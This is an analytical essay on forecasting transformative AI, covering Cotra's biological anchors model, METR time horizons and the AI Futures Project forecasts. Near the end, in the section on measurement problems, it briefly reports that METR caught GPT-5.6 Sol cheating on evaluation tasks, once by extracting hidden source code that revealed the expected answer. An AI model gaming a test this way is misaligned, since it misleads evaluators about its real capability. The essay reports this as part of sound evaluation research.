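In 2020, Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, who worked there, when human-level AI would arrive. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), the foundation wanted the answer to guide its spending on AI safety. Cotra had no long series of past values to start from, as someone forecasting energy use or population would. She defined her target as a transformative model, an AI model that, once many copies of it were running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No such model existed, so she forecast something easier to measure, the year in which a developer could afford enough computation to train one.

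She published the result as a draft. In the post announcing it, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that she had worked mostly on the structure and that many inputs "aren't pinned down well".

### From brains to a date

Cotra began by estimating how much computation the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. The human brain is proof that general intelligence is possible, so she looked for ways to count the computation that went into producing a brain. She settled on six, which she called biological anchors. The table gives her median for each in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), taken from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The last column compares these medians with the roughly $10^{23}$ FLOP it took to train GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

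| Anchor | FLOP needed | Weight | Orders of magnitude above GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% | 5 |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | $10^{32}$ | 15% | 9 |
| Brain-level processing, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% | 10 |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | $3\times10^{34}$ | 30% | 11.5 |
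| Brain-sized network, feedback within 12 days to 32 years | $10^{37}$ | 20% | 14 |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons evolved | $10^{41}$ | 10% | 18 |

"Feedback" means how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change made it better or worse. If a task takes a month to succeed or fail, each lesson takes far more computation than a lesson from guessing the next word of a sentence. Cotra gave the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that all six figures were much too low.

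She then projected how much computation developers could afford. She assumed the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen about a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Algorithmic progress would halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

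If growth is steady and none of the limits is reached, the date follows from one division. Let $G$ be the gap in orders of magnitude between the computation required and the computation affordable today. If affordable computation grows by $c$ orders of magnitude a year and algorithms reduce the requirement by $a$, the gap closes after

$$T=\frac{G}{c+a}$$

For the anchor with the most weight, the gap from GPT-3 is 11.5 orders of magnitude. Falling prices close 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, increased spending closes 0.15 and better algorithms close 0.12, for a total of 0.39. At that rate, the gap closes in 29 years, in 2049. Cotra's full model, which combined all six anchors, had a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. It gave about an 8% chance of advanced AI arriving before 2030 and a 78% chance before 2100.

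The close match is partly luck, because the hand calculation leaves out both the early surge in spending and the limits, which push the date in opposite directions. But a few inputs nearly determine the result, as they did in the Austrian energy study that Keepin reproduced on a calculator.

### What the 2026 retrospective found

In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He thinks most of its premises held up. AI improved mainly because developers used more computation, the improvement was fairly smooth, and Cotra's projections of spending and prices were close. Yet he no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible, and he says the current debate is over dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

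He attributes the forecast's error mainly to its assumption about algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's later estimate, based on data from 2020 to 2025, is 200%. He adds that several smaller errors happened to skew the forecast in the same direction. For example, Cotra left out the possibility that developers would run their training for longer.

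The 30% figure is consistent with the report, since halving the requirement every two to three years means an efficiency gain of 26% to 41% a year. With a gain of 200% a year, efficiency triples annually and the requirement halves in under eight months.

Another of Alexander's figures conflicts with the report. He writes that Cotra expected computation and algorithms together to improve 3.6-fold a year, compared with an actual 10.7-fold. Her long-run inputs multiply to only about 2.3- to 2.6-fold a year. He also gives 3.6 as the actual growth in computation alone, so he may have copied the wrong number. If so, her inputs were further off than he says.

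The 200% figure is uncertain. Alexander notes that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between an easy task, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and a hard one. No one can measure progress on a transformative model directly, because no one has trained one.

### How much one growth rate matters

Suppose the gap is 10 orders of magnitude, and cheaper hardware and higher spending together close 0.4 a year. The table shows how long the rest of the calculation takes under three assumptions about algorithms:

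| Time for algorithms to halve the requirement | Orders of magnitude a year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 0.12 | 19 |
| 16 months | 0.23 | 16 |
| 7.5 months | 0.48 | 11 |

A wrong estimate of the requirement affects the forecast less. Overestimating it tenfold moves the date by only about two years in the slowest case. This is why Alexander finds that keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes Cotra's result. But *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) points out that Cotra spent most of her time on the requirement and relatively little on prices, algorithms and spending. Cotra had written that, of her model's four main components, she had thought least about algorithmic progress.

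Unlike the invented case, Cotra's model limited how much algorithms could contribute. For the anchor with the most weight, the limit was three orders of magnitude. The faster algorithms in the last row would reach it after a little over six years, and hardware and spending would have to close the remaining 4.5 orders of magnitude alone. That would take 17.5 years in total, hardly better than 19. So Alexander's claim that correcting this one input would have brought the forecast very close holds only if the limit is also removed. If efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, algorithms have already reached the limit, which Cotra expected to take decades.

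Some early readers noticed how much the forecast depended on a few numbers. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that, for all the model's elaborate detail, its result depended mostly on the assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper, and remarked in passing that the algorithm forecast came from one paper on image recognition. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research objected that Cotra had made the model overconfident by entering single values for the trends instead of ranges. In the invented case, a forecaster who gave equal chances to 0.12 and 0.48 would have considered 11 years as likely as 19.

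### Computation also grew faster than assumed

Cotra's long-run assumptions about prices and spending imply that affordable computation would grow 1.9-fold a year. The actual figure of 3.6-fold is nearly twice that. Applying the hand calculation to the same gap of 11.5 orders of magnitude shows how much each correction matters:

| Growth in computation | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Year the gap closes |
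|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (assumed) | 1.3-fold (assumed) | 2049 |
| 1.9-fold (assumed) | 3-fold (later estimate) | 2035 |
| 3.6-fold (later estimate) | 1.3-fold (assumed) | 2037 |
| 3.6-fold (later estimate) | 3-fold (later estimate) | 2031 |

Correcting the assumption about algorithms first removes 14 of the 18 years, or 77% of the difference, but correcting it after the one about computation removes only 32%. The two errors had similar effects, so algorithms alone don't explain the difference. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Cotra, though, because she expected faster growth until 2025, and the later estimates mostly describe that period.

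*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* compares Cotra's inputs with those implied by a 2022 forecasting tournament. Of the inputs the tournament covered, the doubling time of spending accounted for the largest part of the difference in the model's output.

The 2031 date depends on growth that may not last. By then the largest training run would use about 1.5 million times as much computation as GPT-3. A forecaster who is sure of 2031 is assuming that a trend will continue, as Chauncey Starr did when he extended the energy trends of the 1960s.

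Alexander cites a more careful recalculation, which John Crox published in 2025 using Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) describes Davidson's model, which replaced steady growth in hardware and algorithms with growth that depends on research spending. According to Alexander, entering Epoch AI's numbers moves that model's date to 2030. But the faster growth rates alone moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034. To reach 2030, Crox also cut the computation required by almost four orders of magnitude, based on his estimate of how much AI research the systems of 2024 could already automate. That estimate is much less certain than the growth rates.

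### Was this assumption drag?

Cotra's main source on algorithms, a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, was new when she used it. They retrained six image-recognition systems and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, a well-known system from 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. The only other systematic study Cotra knew of was from 2013, and a colleague familiar with it thought it implied halving times of 13 to 36 months.

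Cotra assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had measured. Their task was narrow, with a clear score that many researchers could try to improve. A transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement, and researchers could only work toward it indirectly. She invited readers to change the figure and said some would want to change it in the other direction.

Measured in orders of magnitude, her slower rate accounts for about 30% of the gap between her assumption and the later estimate. The other 70% was already in the source's estimate. Alexander explains that AlexNet was an easy target by then and that progress at the frontier was faster.

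This input was therefore wrong from the start, not a case of assumption drag, because the data that would contradict it did not yet exist. More recent data could not have helped her in 2020, but a wider range could have. Frontier progress may also have sped up after 2020, in which case the assumption was reasonable when she made it and this wouldn't be drag either.

Davidson's model is a better candidate for assumption drag. By Alexander's account, it used about the same rate of algorithmic progress as the biological anchors forecast had three years earlier, although Hobbhahn had already used two more years of data to argue, correctly, that progress would be faster.

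### Was the framework unsound?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, had rejected the approach in 2021. He argued that evolution and engineers find designs in such different ways that the amount of computation evolution used is almost useless for estimating how much engineers will need. He also expected some new AI technique to make the calculation obsolete, because if current methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then.

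In Yudkowsky's objection, which he wrote as a dialogue, an imagined spokesman for Open Philanthropy replies that the model already includes algorithmic progress. Alexander's 2022 review adds to this reply that the model is not very sensitive to that term. This was roughly true with a limit of three orders of magnitude, as the invented case shows. But the limit was also an assumption, so the reply did not defend the forecast.

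Alexander now thinks Yudkowsky was partly right. In his view, no new approach has appeared, and AI has kept improving predictably as developers add computation. But he thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect advanced AI before 2050, because Yudkowsky's argument allowed for either current methods or new ones to succeed early.

A critic replied to Alexander on the forum LessWrong later that month, arguing that this is too lenient on Cotra. Rough estimates work when each input is off by a factor of about two, because some of the errors cancel, and five such errors typically combine to a factor of less than five. But if the forecaster has no idea what the right input is, a rough estimate doesn't work, and averaging several guesses only hides the forecaster's ignorance. The critic's main example is the evolution anchor, in which nematode worms do most of the computing.

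Cotra's anchors look more like rival theories than noisy measurements of the same thing. They span 13 orders of magnitude, so most must be badly wrong. Alexander replies in effect that the highest and lowest cancel, leaving an average near the most plausible anchor, and admits that this may have been luck. The growth rates caused the late date. The anchors probably did not, since the result depends so weakly on them. The critic's reasoning about rough estimates is too generous when applied to growth rates, because an error by a factor of 2.3 in one year's growth compounds to a factor of about 4,000 over ten years.

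The critic also thinks a new approach has arrived. Since about 2024, developers have improved their systems by letting them do more computation while answering, which Cotra's model leaves out. Alexander considers this change too small to matter in a model that spans 12 orders of magnitude. Another commenter agrees, because the extra computation soon costs more than hiring a person. Either view is reasonable, since Yudkowsky did not specify in his prediction how large a change would count as a new approach.

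### Were the inputs chosen to fit the date?

A reader commenting under the retrospective suggested a less technical explanation, that social pressure may have more or less settled the date beforehand. If Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted some other input to keep what the commenter called "a reasonable-sounding bottom line". The commenter saw this as the motivated reasoning that most people do, not as deceit. Sterman similarly argued that energy modelers check a surprising result more carefully than one that matches everyone else's.

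Alexander replied that the details had made him doubt this. He argued that Cotra had little freedom in choosing that input because only one usable study existed, and that rounding its result up instead of down would still have produced a date far too late. The invented case partly supports him, since using the study's rate without adjustment shortens the wait from 19 years to 16, not to 11.

The commenter replied that Cotra had other ways to reach an earlier date, as she showed in August 2022, when she moved her own median to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. She had decided that automating AI research might be enough to transform the world, which requires less capable systems than automating all of science. She also thought that short feedback might be enough for training and that growing investment would speed up research. She had underestimated how much computation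 a dollar bought in 2020 almost tenfold. None of her main reasons was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. She attributed the changes mostly to further thought and discussion, not to events.

Another forecaster recalled on LessWrong that he had entered his own values in Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. A supporter commenting under *Draft report on AI timelines* saw it as a strength that people who disagree about the inputs can still use the same model. But if the model can produce 2030 or 2050 depending on the inputs, its structure provides little evidence for either date. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) favored the biological anchors forecast over its rivals but considered it less reliable because of its many uncertain assumptions.

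No one can rule out the commenter's explanation, since it would fit almost any inputs. In the 2022 update, Cotra described social pressures in both directions. She had an incentive to revise slowly, because a large revision would make her earlier judgment look worse, but most of the people around her expected AI sooner than she did, and hardly anyone criticized her for dates that were too early. The incentive to revise slowly could cause assumption drag even in a forecaster who is aware of it.

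### An unresolved date

Cotra's inputs can be scored, because companies have since spent the money and researchers have measured the algorithms, but her date can't be scored yet. As of October 2026, no AI system has had an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Alexander calls the date implausible by comparison with more recent forecasts, and his critic declares that Yudkowsky was right and Cotra was wrong, although the event has not happened. If progress stalls for 20 years, a median of 2050 could still prove accurate even though the growth rates behind it were wrong, just as the 1963 energy study got 1980 right because two mistakes canceled.

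The arrival of advanced AI before 2030 would be real evidence against her model, but a single event would not be conclusive either. Her model gave about an 8% chance to a date before 2030, so an early arrival would favor a forecaster who gave 50% by a ratio of about six to one.

Cotra has since made forecasts that can be checked within a year. At the end of 2024 she predicted that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach about $17 billion in December 2025. The reported figure was $30.5 billion. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she says she suspects that the starting figure she was given, $4.5 billion, was too low. If it was really $6.4 billion, as a friend estimated, the growth rate she assumed would have produced a forecast of about $24 billion, and her error would have been 21% instead of 44%. She also overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark in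 the same survey.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI systems would almost fully automate AI research at the leading company by the end of the year. In early March, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her January forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

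## AI forecasts based on task length and expert surveys

In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a long series of measurements showing how close AI was to doing a skilled person's work. Cotra had no such series in 2020. Forecasters could now extend a trend in what AI systems can do instead of estimating how much computation a future system would need.

METR's measure is the task time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In the version that METR (2026) sets out, the chance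 of success on a task that takes a person $t$ hours is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is $h\times 4^{-1/\beta}$. For a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 1.2 hours if $\beta$ is 0.6 and 3 hours if $\beta$ is 1.

A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean the system can work alone for 12 hours, or that it can do 12 hours of any job. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them automatically. Success also varies a lot between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that were 90 minutes to three hours long, and failed every time on another third.

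### How a doubling time becomes a date

If the horizon is $h_0$ today and doubles every $D$ months, it reaches a target $H$ after

$$T=D\,\log_2\frac{H}{h_0}$$

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching a work month, about 167 hours, would take another 3.8 doublings.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Months needed | Date reached |
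|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original trend, March 2025 | 27 | May 2028 |
| 4 months | AI Futures Project forecaster, April 2026 | 15 | May 2027 |
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024, January 2026 | 11 | January 2027 |

The doubling time is a core assumption because it moves the date by up to 16 months. The starting point matters less. If the true horizon in February was 6 hours, it would reach a work month one doubling later, a delay of four months in the middle row.

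### Why the doubling time fell

The seven-month figure went out of date quickly. In January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since it came out. A doubling time of seven months would have meant 2.4-fold growth.

The fall to 89 days is not all new information about AI, though. METR (2026) also changed its set of tasks in January, and reported doubling times for several periods:

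| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Leaving out the models from before 2024 shortens the doubling time from 196 to 109 days without any change of tasks. That is about 80% of the fall. The new tasks account for the rest. On them, two versions of GPT-4 did worse than before and GPT-5 did better, which made the trend steeper. (For the earliest models, METR had to reuse the old results, which partly explains why the first row doesn't change.)

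*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), a preprint by a single independent author, offers a rough check. Costa compared the seven systems that METR measured on both sets of tasks and found that one doubling on the old set corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Dividing 109 days by 1.2 gives about 90, so the change of tasks is enough to explain the last step. With only seven systems, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.02 to 1.39.

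Using a seven-month doubling time in early 2025 is hard to call assumption drag. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's first report mentioned that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported this. Forecasters had to choose between the long-term trend and the faster recent one without knowing which would continue. By the end of 2025, horizons had grown much faster than the long-term trend implied, and the seven-month figure was much harder to defend.

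### The AI 2027 and AI Futures models

The best-known forecasts that use these measurements come from the AI Futures Project, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a detailed scenario. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes it, AI agents improve gradually through 2026, coding agents greatly speed up AI research in 2027, and AI far beyond human ability arrives by early 2028. Scott Alexander, who wrote the 2026 retrospective on biological anchors, helped write the scenario, so he was not a neutral judge of Cotra's later date.

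The project's later AI Futures Model forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecaster assumes what time horizon this requires, and the model estimates when AI will reach it, accounting for AI speeding up its own development.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months. Kokotajlo cut it to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, citing METR's new tasks and the results of newer models. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

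The doubling time changed because newer data replaced an old assumption, but the change in the required horizon was a judgment, since no one has built an automated coder and measured its horizon.

#### Does the shape of the curve matter?

A simple calculation shows how much these inputs matter compared with the model's structure. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, and a work year is about 2,000 hours. The third column assumes a constant doubling time, and the last column assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

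| Doubling time at the start | Required horizon | Months needed, constant | Months needed, accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 68 | 40 |
| 4 months | 3 years | 50 | 29 |
| 4 months | 1 year | 43 | 27 |

Kokotajlo's two revisions together move the forecast 25 months earlier if the doubling time is constant and 13 months earlier if it is shrinking. Switching from a constant to a shrinking doubling time moves it 16 to 28 months earlier, so the choice of curve matters at least as much as the revisions. His new inputs with a constant doubling time would give a date in September 2029. His actual median of mid-2028 is close to the date with a shrinking doubling time, although his model is far more detailed than this one.

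If the first doubling on the accelerating curve takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, an infinite number of doublings takes only 40 months. Someone who accepts this curve therefore gets a date within 40 months, however long a horizon she thinks is necessary. This result is odd but might make sense, because a person who can run a five-year project may need few extra skills to run a ten-year one. But nobody can check this against past horizons, which were minutes and hours long.

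In 2025, critics questioned the assumed acceleration. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter replied that an accelerating curve from AI 2027 showed 4 hours at the end of 2025, and called GPT-5's result strong evidence against that curve. He doubted that anyone would release a model with eight times GPT-5's horizon that year.

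He was right about 2025, but the curve was not far off. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, puts the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours in early 2026. If the curve is steep enough, a forecast can be badly wrong about the level on a given date but only a few months late.

The data are not enough to determine the shape of the trend in task length. METR prefers steady exponential growth because it fitted the results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. For the models since 2023, however, four different curves fit about equally well, including one that levels off, and their forecasts differ widely.

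In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published another update, with more methods for forecasting automated coding, and its forecasters conceded part of the criticism. They acknowledged that disagreement about how much the trend will accelerate leads to vastly different predictions, and that it is unclear what horizon, if any, would be enough.

They now give the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo assumed that the uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028, about the same as his April forecast.

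This method depends less on the shape of the curve and much more on the starting uplift, which no one has measured well. If the uplift was 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible value, the wait is 44 months. If it was 4, the average that Anthropic employees gave in an April survey, the wait is 13 months. Kokotajlo was struck that his three methods gave nearly the same answer, but he guessed the inputs to all of them and already had a date in mind. The forecasters say they may have been biased toward confirming their existing views, much as Sterman suspected energy modelers were.

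#### Grading AI 2027

The project also checks its scenario against events. In April it estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, which would mean the automated coder arrives in 2028. In August it raised the estimate to 70–90%. The two figures are not directly comparable because the forecasters dropped some older predictions from the later assessment. They also reported clear misses. Public concern about AI had grown much less than they expected, and there was no sign that China had merged its AI projects.

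Even a good grade so far is weak evidence for the scenario's most important claim, that progress will accelerate sharply in 2027. The scenario predicted gradual improvement for 2025 and 2026, which someone extending the trend would have predicted too.

The original model gave December 2028 for a milestone slightly beyond the automated coder. Lifland had allowed for mistakes in the model, so his own median was 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate.

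### Expert panels and Metaculus

Other forecasters rely on judgment without an explicit model. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2022 tournament whose results were later compared with Cotra's inputs. It asked participants how likely an AI system was to reach gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on shorter-range questions, gave this about a 2% chance, and AI experts about 9%. Systems from two companies reached that level in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several standard AI tests.

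These forecasters still had to assume a rate of AI progress, and the rate they assumed was too low. But a single unexpected surge in progress could have caused all of their misses, and forecasters can also overestimate progress, as Cotra did for benchmarks in 2025.

On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, some of the median dates for general AI have moved later. Disappointing progress could explain this, but a median can also move later without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance each year that general AI will arrive. Her median is always about 6.6 years away, so each year that passes without general AI moves the date a year later. She has become more pessimistic only if she has lowered her 10% estimate.

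### Evidence of slower progress

Forecasters who adopted the 89-day doubling time may have repeated the mistake of the Danish road forecasters, who took a temporary fluctuation for a lasting trend. *METR Time Horizons* gives a reason to expect a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly increasing the computation they used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. Spending on this training can grow much faster than their total spending only while it is a small share of the total.

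Naam argues that AI does far worse on real work than METR's tests suggest. He calculates that AI can complete research tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about nine minutes inside Google with an 80% success rate. Estimates based on METR's tests and a general index of AI capability are 33 and 41 times as long.

Some of this gap is expected, because METR's testers came to each task with little background and an employee who knows the code could finish much faster. Naam says people had already estimated that this could make up to a tenfold difference. A constant gap of any size would not change the doubling time, so his more important claim is that the gap is growing.

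OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures that help test this. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range, gives a rough horizon for each month:

| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
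|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The length of real research tasks that AI can complete has grown at nearly the same rate as on METR's tests when measured at 50% success, but it has hardly grown at 80%. On METR's own tasks, the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar, so forecasters have had little reason to worry about which one they used. If the trends diverge in real work, the required success rate becomes a core assumption too. A company might use an agent that fails half the time if the failures are easy to spot, but it could not lay off its engineers and rely on that agent instead.

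The 80% figures are less reliable than the 50% ones because they extend the curve well below the two-hour tasks. Researchers may also have started giving agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

In November 2026, METR updated its tests, which now include longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concludes that the abilities needed for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker where success depends on judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. If AI research needs this kind of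 judgment, extending the trend in coding will give too early a forecast.

METR, however, examined Anthropic's internal data and, as Naam reports, estimated that the company's own index of AI capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. If so, even a forecaster with an up-to-date doubling time could underestimate progress. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that higher spending explains much of the acceleration, in which case it would last only as long as spending keeps growing at that pace. Outsiders can't easily settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

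### Problems with the measurements

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It also tested other reasonable ways of analyzing the same results. The last column converts each change into a delay, assuming a doubling time of four months:

| Change in the analysis | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Delay in the forecast |
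|---|---|---|
| Correcting the mistake | Up to 20% lower | 1.3 months |
| Allowing for errors in task lengths | About 30% lower, very uncertain | 2 months |
| Using a different curve | Up to 35% lower | 2.5 months |
| Leaving out published tasks (Opus 4.6 only) | 40% lower | 3 months |

These delays are small compared with the 16-month gap between forecasts that use doubling times of seven months and 89 days, because an error in the starting level doesn't compound. But most of these changes lower the newest models' horizons more than the older ones', so they also slow the trend a little.

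The curve METR fits to a model's results can give a shorter time horizon when those results improve. When METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model sometimes fails very easy tasks, and the curve can fit those failures only by sloping gently, which also raises the predicted success rate on long tasks. Without the failures, the curve can drop more steeply.

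Long tasks are the weakest part of the data. Of the 228 tasks in the January version, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours, and since May 2026 METR has warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on these tasks. The one-year horizon in Kokotajlo's forecast is about 125 times that 16-hour limit.

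Assumption drag is hard to detect once the best models complete nearly all the tasks, because the tests can't show whether the time horizon is still doubling every four months. A forecaster could keep an outdated doubling time, too short or too long, without ignoring any data.

Models can also cheat. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a very small, biased sample of people.

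A second source of data would help, but few exist. In Costa's audit, 52 of the 71 quantitative results came from METR, and only seven of the 62 AI systems had both a METR horizon and a public estimate of the computation used to train them. He chose the systems for his own analysis, so these shares may not hold for the field. Any error in METR's tasks affects every forecast that extends its trend.
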